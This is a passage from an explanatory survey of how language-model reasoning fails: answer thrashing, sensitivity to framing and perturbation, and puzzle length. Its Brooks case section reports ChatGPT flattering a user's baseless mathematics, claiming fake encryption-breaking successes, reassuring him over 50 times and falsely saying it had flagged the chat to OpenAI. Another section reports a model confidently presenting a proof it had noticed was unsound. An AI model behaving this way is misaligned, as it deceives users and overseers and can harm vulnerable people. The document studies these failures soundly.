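Both results fit the idea that the model recognized the problem and had an answer ready before working through it. But they come from a single transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report testing whether the model writes 24 when the "say 48" feature is switched off.

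The case still bears on unusual framings because Opus 4.6 wrote a learned answer instead of the one its correct working supported. By contrast, when researchers swapped written working between runs of Qwen3-0.6B, bad working led to bad answers. A model might make the same error as Opus 4.6 on an altered version of a well-known problem, solving the new version correctly but writing the old answer. Nobody has shown that this explains failures on altered problems, but researchers who score only final answers would be unable to tell.

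A program that used the faulty label would even have marked the self-contradictory reply as correct.

### Signs of panic and frustration

Anthropic also found features related to emotion. One that represents panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Another, related to apologizing for verbal slips or typos, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. A third, related to frustration, was active in some of those transcripts and in other cases where the model was stuck.

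In one of those other cases, the model was trying to evaluate an integral I. Its method led to

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I,

which is true but useless. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and remarked on how symmetric the integral was. This reasoning is coherent, because the model correctly saw that it had made no progress. The frustration feature is therefore a poor sign of lost coherence.

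These names describe the concepts researchers associate with the features. They don't establish that the model feels anything, and Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude at all. The cases appear in the card's section on model welfare, so Anthropic had reason to look for distress. A model that calmly worked out 24 and wrote 48 would be just as incoherent, but a search for distress might miss it.

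### How often answer thrashing occurs

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, estimated that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts and was about 70% less frequent than in the training of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, so only a small share of those episodes can have involved answer thrashing.

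In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the right output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

The April card also revised the explanation. Anthropic had first blamed wrong labels, but it later found answer thrashing in other situations, including on variable names in code, and concluded that memorized sequences in general can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarizes the card's findings, describes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" instead of the intended 405 or 810. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of the intended "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

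Anthropic averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples. Activity related to stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while the model struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. This timing suggests that the emotional activity was a response to the error, not its cause, though individual examples may have differed from the average.

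Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it expects the behaviour to be very rare outside training for both models. That expectation is plausible, but a small pilot could easily miss such rare behaviour. If it occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a pilot of 10,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

It is unclear whether the behaviour continued in later models. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) nor its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) has a section under that name. Both have sections on behaviour during training, so the missing heading doesn't show that the problem had gone away.

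### An inequality that could not be proved

Another case in the Mythos Preview card does involve an unusual framing. The model had to prove an algebraic inequality, but the problem was ill-posed and the inequality could not be proved as stated. A simple invented example is "Prove that x² ≥ x", which is true for whole numbers but false for x = 1/2, so the problem needs a condition on x.

According to Anthropic, the model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried to write a proof anyway. It wrote that it was stuck and said it was giving up, but it kept going. Eventually it set the free variables to zero, which is like checking x² ≥ x only for x = 0. It went over this approach 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

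Fan and colleagues saw a very similar pattern in reasoning models from 2025, which often identified a missing premise early but answered anyway. So this failure still occurred in a frontier model from 2026, although one transcript isn't enough to tell whether it had become less common.

### Three weeks of invented mathematics

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto and had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. Over the next 21 days, he talked with it for about 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could bring down the internet. Hill and Freedman (2025) investigated the case for the New York Times. DT Next also published the full article, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

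Brooks gave the reporters his whole chat history. He had written about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT had written more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search and summarize the rest, and sent parts to outside experts.

The conversation moved from pi to number theory and physics. When Brooks said that current methods of modelling the world seemed two-dimensional, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who reviewed the transcript, considers this the point where the replies became flattering. ChatGPT soon described a vague idea about mathematics and time as "revolutionary". Futurism reports that Brooks and the chatbot named the theory "chronoarithmics" because it hinted at numbers interacting with time.

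According to the theory, numbers can "emerge" over time rather than being static. ChatGPT claimed that the theory could help with logistics, astronomy, quantum physics and cryptography. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break standard encryption. The first programs were real but made little progress, and ChatGPT later reported successes that had not happened.

The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the material for the reporters and found neither the formulas nor the programs persuasive. He noticed that the text mixed the precise meanings of technical terms with informal ones. This is a subtle failure of coherence, because each line of an argument can look sound while its key words change meaning. It is much harder for an amateur to spot than a model writing 24 and 48 in consecutive lines.

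Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the work was real, and it reassured him each time. Each reply drew on a conversation that already treated the theory as a breakthrough, so the replies were not independent checks. Even a new chat might not have helped much, because ChatGPT's memory feature could bring in information from earlier chats.

Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put its chance of being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT with this estimate, it eventually conceded.

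Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the chat history and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Fortune's Chinese edition).

### The conversation as a framing

The unusual framing was the earlier conversation, which was part of the input to every new reply. This could therefore happen even if none of Brooks's messages was strange.

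Hill and Freedman tested this informally. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it in a first message, but a Gemini model went along with it when the prompt contained a history of agreement.

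This comparison suggests that the history made the difference. Fewer than 20 messages were enough, provided that they came from a conversation that had already gone wrong. This suggests that a conversation need not be very long to have this effect, although Toner and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, both emphasize length.

But the reporters didn't run a controlled experiment. Brooks's message to Gemini used different words from the excerpts, he may have been using a different Gemini model, and the article doesn't say how many times the reporters repeated each test. Petrov and colleagues provide better evidence of a similar effect. When they asked models to prove false theorems, the models accepted more of the theorems that appeared to be their own earlier suggestions.

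### What the companies said and changed

An OpenAI support agent told Brooks that his case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". A company spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI was working on how its models behave, both in situations such as role play and more generally.

The week the article appeared, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would get better at detecting distress and remind users to take breaks during long sessions. It also released GPT-5 and said that reducing sycophancy had been one of its aims. The article doesn't show that Brooks's case prompted any of these changes. Most of them also wouldn't directly address the mathematical error, since ChatGPT can still falsely assure a user who takes breaks that a formula works. Askell said Anthropic was working on getting Claude to treat users' theories critically, which is more relevant to that error.

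### How much a single case can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The triangle transcript shows that a model can work out the right answer and then fail to write it. The Brooks transcript shows that a chatbot can keep endorsing baseless mathematics despite dozens of requests for honesty. Researchers can also use cases like these to learn what a failure looks like and search for it in larger collections of transcripts.

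Case reports can't show how often models lose coherence, because people choose cases for being striking. The reporters found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit. Someone whose chatbot rejected a homemade theory on the first day would have had little reason to post about it. Anthropic could estimate the rate of answer thrashing only by examining training transcripts in general, not just its examples.

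No comparable figure exists for invented mathematics. The nearest is an OpenAI estimate, quoted by Santa Clara University, that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million users. The estimate measures possible signs of illness in users, not false statements by the chatbot, and most of these users' conversations may have nothing to do with mathematics.

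Causes are just as hard to establish. Anthropic's first explanation of answer thrashing was reasonable for the cases it had examined, but Anthropic had to revise it two months later, when more varied cases turned up. In the Brooks conversation, flattery, the length of the chat, the memory feature and the user's growing excitement all coincided. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode and thought Brooks's cannabis use had contributed. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic. That dispute is about why Brooks believed ChatGPT, not why ChatGPT endorsed the theory.

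Researchers could study the second question without involving a vulnerable person. They could ask one model many times whether chronoarithmics is sound, sometimes with no earlier conversation, sometimes after a flattering one and sometimes after a neutral one of the same length.

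## How the mathematical findings compare with the robustness of model reasoning in general

Nearly all the failures in the earlier experiments involve mathematics, partly because researchers chose to test it. Models also fail in similar ways when someone rewords, alters or lengthens other kinds of tasks, including programming and questions about what other people believe. But few studies make the same change to mathematical and non-mathematical tasks, so most comparisons give only a rough idea of whether mathematics is a special case.

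### Rewording and prompt format outside mathematics

Song and colleagues' survey classifies reasoning failures by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. Embodied reasoning deals with the physical world, informal reasoning relies on intuition, and formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in mathematics, logic and code. Some failures are fundamental, meaning they come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks. Others are limited to one area of application. In a robustness failure, a model's performance looks adequate but changes when the task changes slightly. Most of the framing failures in mathematics are of this kind.

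The survey lists many such failures in informal reasoning. GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, but simple changes to the tests still cause errors. Models also give contradictory moral judgements when someone rewords a question slightly or asks it in another language.

These results on moral questions make it less likely that framing failures come only from weak arithmetic or leaked mathematics problems, since moral questions involve no arithmetic. But they are harder to interpret than the mathematical results. A script can confirm that a renamed candle problem still has the answer 33, but it is much harder to confirm that "Is it wrong to break a promise?" and "Is it wrong to let a friend down?" deserve the same answer.

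The layout of a prompt can matter too. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites a 2026 study of business applications by Bogavelli and colleagues, in which changes of formatting, word order or language lowered performance by up to 40 percentage points, and smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones. Translating a prompt changes far more than its format, but a similarly large drop also occurred in mathematics. Llama-3-8B's score on original GSM8K problems fell by 34 points when Długosz and colleagues only rephrased the worked examples in the prompt.

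### Equivalent formulas that lead to different programs

Programming allows a cleaner test because a computer can run the result. In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) asked models to write C programs from prompts that contained formulas. One program had to list every *b*-digit number that is the *b*-th power of a natural number. For *b* = 2, these are 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81. The prompt gave the condition either as x = a^b or as the equivalent x + b = a^b + b. GPT-4o wrote programs that behaved differently for the two versions.

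For the main test, the researchers made one to five harmless changes to the formula in each of 33 prompts, such as adding the same number to both sides. They counted a program as correct if it matched a reference program on 100 random inputs, and calculated

robustness = (equivalent formulas that led to a correct program) / (all equivalent formulas tried)

GPT-4o averaged 83.9%. Every model did worse as the number of changes grew.

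The researchers also compared two kinds of prompt. A translation prompt might give the formula F = 9.8ab/d² for the force between two bodies and ask for a program that calculates F. A reasoning prompt might give the same formula and ask for the work needed to move one body from distance c to distance e, so the model has to integrate to get 9.8ab(1/c − 1/e). Across the models, average robustness was 83.8% for translation prompts and 42.9% for reasoning prompts. Compared with the original formulas, scores fell by about 8% for translation prompts and 30% for reasoning prompts.

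Reasoning prompts may cause more errors than translation prompts because the model has to work with the extra terms, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. In a translation prompt, it can copy the formula without understanding it. If the formula becomes 9.8ab/d² × 7 / 7, the copied version still gives the right force. This explanation is simpler than concluding that mathematical reasoning is unusually fragile.

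Sarker and colleagues also searched for the most harmful changes. On reasoning prompts, GPT-3.5's robustness averaged 36.1% with randomly chosen changes and 14.6% with those found by the search. The newer o4-mini lost only 1.95% after five of the changes found by the search.

Simplifying each formula with a conventional program before giving it to the model raised average robustness from 54.1% to 74.4%. Since the simplified formulas mean the same as the cluttered ones, the improvement is good evidence that the clutter caused many of the failures. Other failures were unrelated to the formulas. For instance, CodeLlama wrote about 600 programs that did not read the user's input.

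### Mistakes inserted into a solution

A perturbation can also affect the working instead of the question. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They compared the correct steps with a disturbed version, using 100 problems for each of five disturbances:

- **Wrong calculation.** One result is false, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- **Changed units.** The solution switches from minutes to seconds, for example.
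- **False claim.** After a correct equation, the text adds that the author of the problem thinks the result is something else.
- **Skipped steps.** The solution breaks off with "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Extra steps.** The solution contains unnecessary remarks.

The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for seven of the models. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
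|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Wrong calculations did the most damage. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half. The disturbed solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved that to get 27 instead of the correct 28. Gemini 3 Flash identified a similar error in another problem as a typo and recalculated.

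GPT-5.2 fell from 99 correct answers to 92 after a wrong calculation. The paper doesn't mark this drop as significant, but it doesn't mark Llama's 35-point drop either, so the missing mark means little. GPT-5.2 had only one wrong answer to begin with, so either seven correct answers became wrong and none were corrected, or eight became wrong and one was corrected. The exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.02 in the first case and p ≈ 0.04 in the second. The drop is probably real, though testing 13 models makes this less certain.

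Changed units and extra steps are weaker tests than they appear. Many of the problems don't specify a unit for the answer, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, so a model that correctly continues in the changed unit, such as seconds, can be marked wrong. This may be why changing the units still lowered the performance of some large models. In the paper's example of extra steps, the disturbed solution already contains the final answer. Ignoring the extra steps is therefore much easier than ignoring the irrelevant remarks in GSM-NoOp, where the model has to solve the whole problem itself.

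Larger models were much better at handling wrong calculations. Aravindan and Kejriwal measured robustness as accuracy with the disturbed steps divided by accuracy with the correct ones. With each tenfold increase in parameters, this ratio rose by 0.19 for wrong calculations but only 0.006 for extra steps, where small models were already near the ceiling. These increases are approximate because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which the companies don't publish.

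### Interruptions in a model's own chain of thought

A model might trust a partial solution because a user supplied it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) avoids this problem by intervening in the model's own reasoning. It applies the same interventions in three fields, so it is one of the few direct comparisons between mathematics and other subjects.

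They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They kept only problems that all nine models had solved. This left 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.
2. They cut each model's chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. At each point, they made one of seven changes. They inserted a correct step from another model, a wrong step, a false fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters or the start of an unrelated chain of thought, or they paraphrased all the working so far.
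4. The original model continued from there eight times. It passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Most of the models recovered nearly every time in all three fields. Earlier disturbances did more harm, and the smallest model recovered least often. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and still 99.1% after five. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

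Besides size, training models to check their own working seems to help. In von Recum and colleagues' test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scored 95.0% on logic after one wrong step. Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks that training, scored only 61% after a wrong calculation in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test. The gap is large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and von Recum and colleagues had selected problems that the models could solve.

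In another test, one model continued another's disturbed reasoning. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, it solved 67.1%, only slightly more than the 65.3% it solved with its own reasoning. Recovery thus depended mainly on which model finished the solution. This may be why bad reasoning did such lasting damage to the tiny Qwen3-0.6B in the earlier experiment that exchanged reasoning between runs.

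In mathematics, the most consistent drop came from the paraphrase, although it was meant to change only the style, whereas in science and logic the neutral insertions (Wikipedia text and random characters) did the most harm. Von Recum and colleagues think this is because the paraphrase removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". After a paraphrase, the models continued in the more confident style, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to about 8%. An early paraphrase also shortened the chain of thought by about 60% in four of five models.

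Imperfect paraphrases may be part of the reason. GPT-5.1 judged that 7% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases did not preserve the reasoning. But it also rejected 8% of the logic paraphrases, and paraphrasing did less damage in logic, so imperfect paraphrases are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To test whether doubt helps, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each disturbance in the logic problems. This raised the pass rate by 20.5 points when the disturbance was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early on. For the other disturbances, the gain was usually less than three points. Doubt therefore seems most useful when the model has started working on the wrong task.

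Recovery also came with longer reasoning, as with the CatAttack triggers. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the chain of thought grew by 53% to 665%, depending on the model, with a median of 158%.

These results are more encouraging than *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models, or more so. The survey covers work up to June 2025 and includes attacks, safety and privacy as well as reasoning errors. It cites studies in which reasoning models were worse than others at declining unanswerable questions. Fan and colleagues found a similar result for mathematics problems with missing premises. So a model can be good at recovering from a wrong step and still be bad at saying that a question has no answer.

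### Puzzles that grow longer

The most famous evidence of a general weakness in reasoning comes from making puzzles longer rather than rewording them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size to compare reasoning models with similar models that don't write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest.

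Lawsen and a co-author, who credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They object that the experiment did not distinguish "reasoning from typing", since a model could have a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but be unable to print every move. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk solution would take about 328,000 tokens.

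Another objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Six pairs therefore can't cross in a boat for three, so some of the original puzzles had no solution and models were bound to fail them.

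This is a serious flaw in the River Crossing results, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated that puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the study concludes that token limits were not the main constraint. This isn't conclusive, because a model might stop early when a full solution would be very long. In the Apple experiment, models did write less once the puzzles became too hard for them.

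*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It asked only for the first *c* moves with 10 disks, labelled the disks in random order so that memorized solutions would not work, and told the model how to find each move. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk to move, counting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, so failure to find a strategy can't explain the errors.

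A small, constant error rate can produce a collapse like this without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Copying errors could explain some failures on scrambled text in the same way.

The errors can be quite basic. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a 7-disk puzzle, then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved after move 63, which would be right for six disks, but seven take 127. This is a coherence failure, because the claimed result contradicts the moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write out the position after every move, which helps distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the disks are.

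Frontier models of 2026 still have this kind of difficulty on at least one other task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems based on circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six. Both models' accuracy collapsed on much deeper circuits, but was substantially higher when they could write and run code. This suggests that they often had the right method but could not reliably carry out so many steps in text.

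### What is different about mathematics

Mathematical answers, unlike answers to many moral questions, are easy to check, so a simple program can determine which ones to reward during training. Wang and colleagues call this a verifiable reward and describe training with such rewards as a prevailing method for reasoning models. The same method works for code that can be run.

If this training also teaches models to notice errors, they should be better at spotting them in arithmetic than in less familiar tasks. Von Recum and colleagues tested this with an existing benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a solution. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of the benchmark's five tasks.

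| Model | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Logical deduction | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.7 | 92.0 | 78.3 | 50.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.3 | 94.6 | 66.9 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.4 | 86.3 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 35.0 |

The reasoning models found arithmetic errors far more reliably than sorting errors, but they also tracked swapped objects well, so the advantage isn't limited to mathematics. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, was much weaker on arithmetic. Training on checkable answers may explain this difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

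Mathematics also has many public test sets, whose answers can leak into training data. Leaked answers can make rewording look more harmful than it is, but in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment they could make models look more robust than they are. A model that remembers that Mark ends up with 28 buttons can give the right answer without noticing that 42 + 14 is not 54, so some apparent recoveries may be due to memory.

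Few studies have directly compared mathematical reasoning with reasoning in other fields. In 2023, Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, and GPT-4 did worse under the new rules in chess and programming as well as in arithmetic. Sarker and colleagues compared two uses of the same formulas, but both involved mathematics. Von Recum and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, but most of their models scored close to 100% in every field, which makes small differences between fields hard to see.
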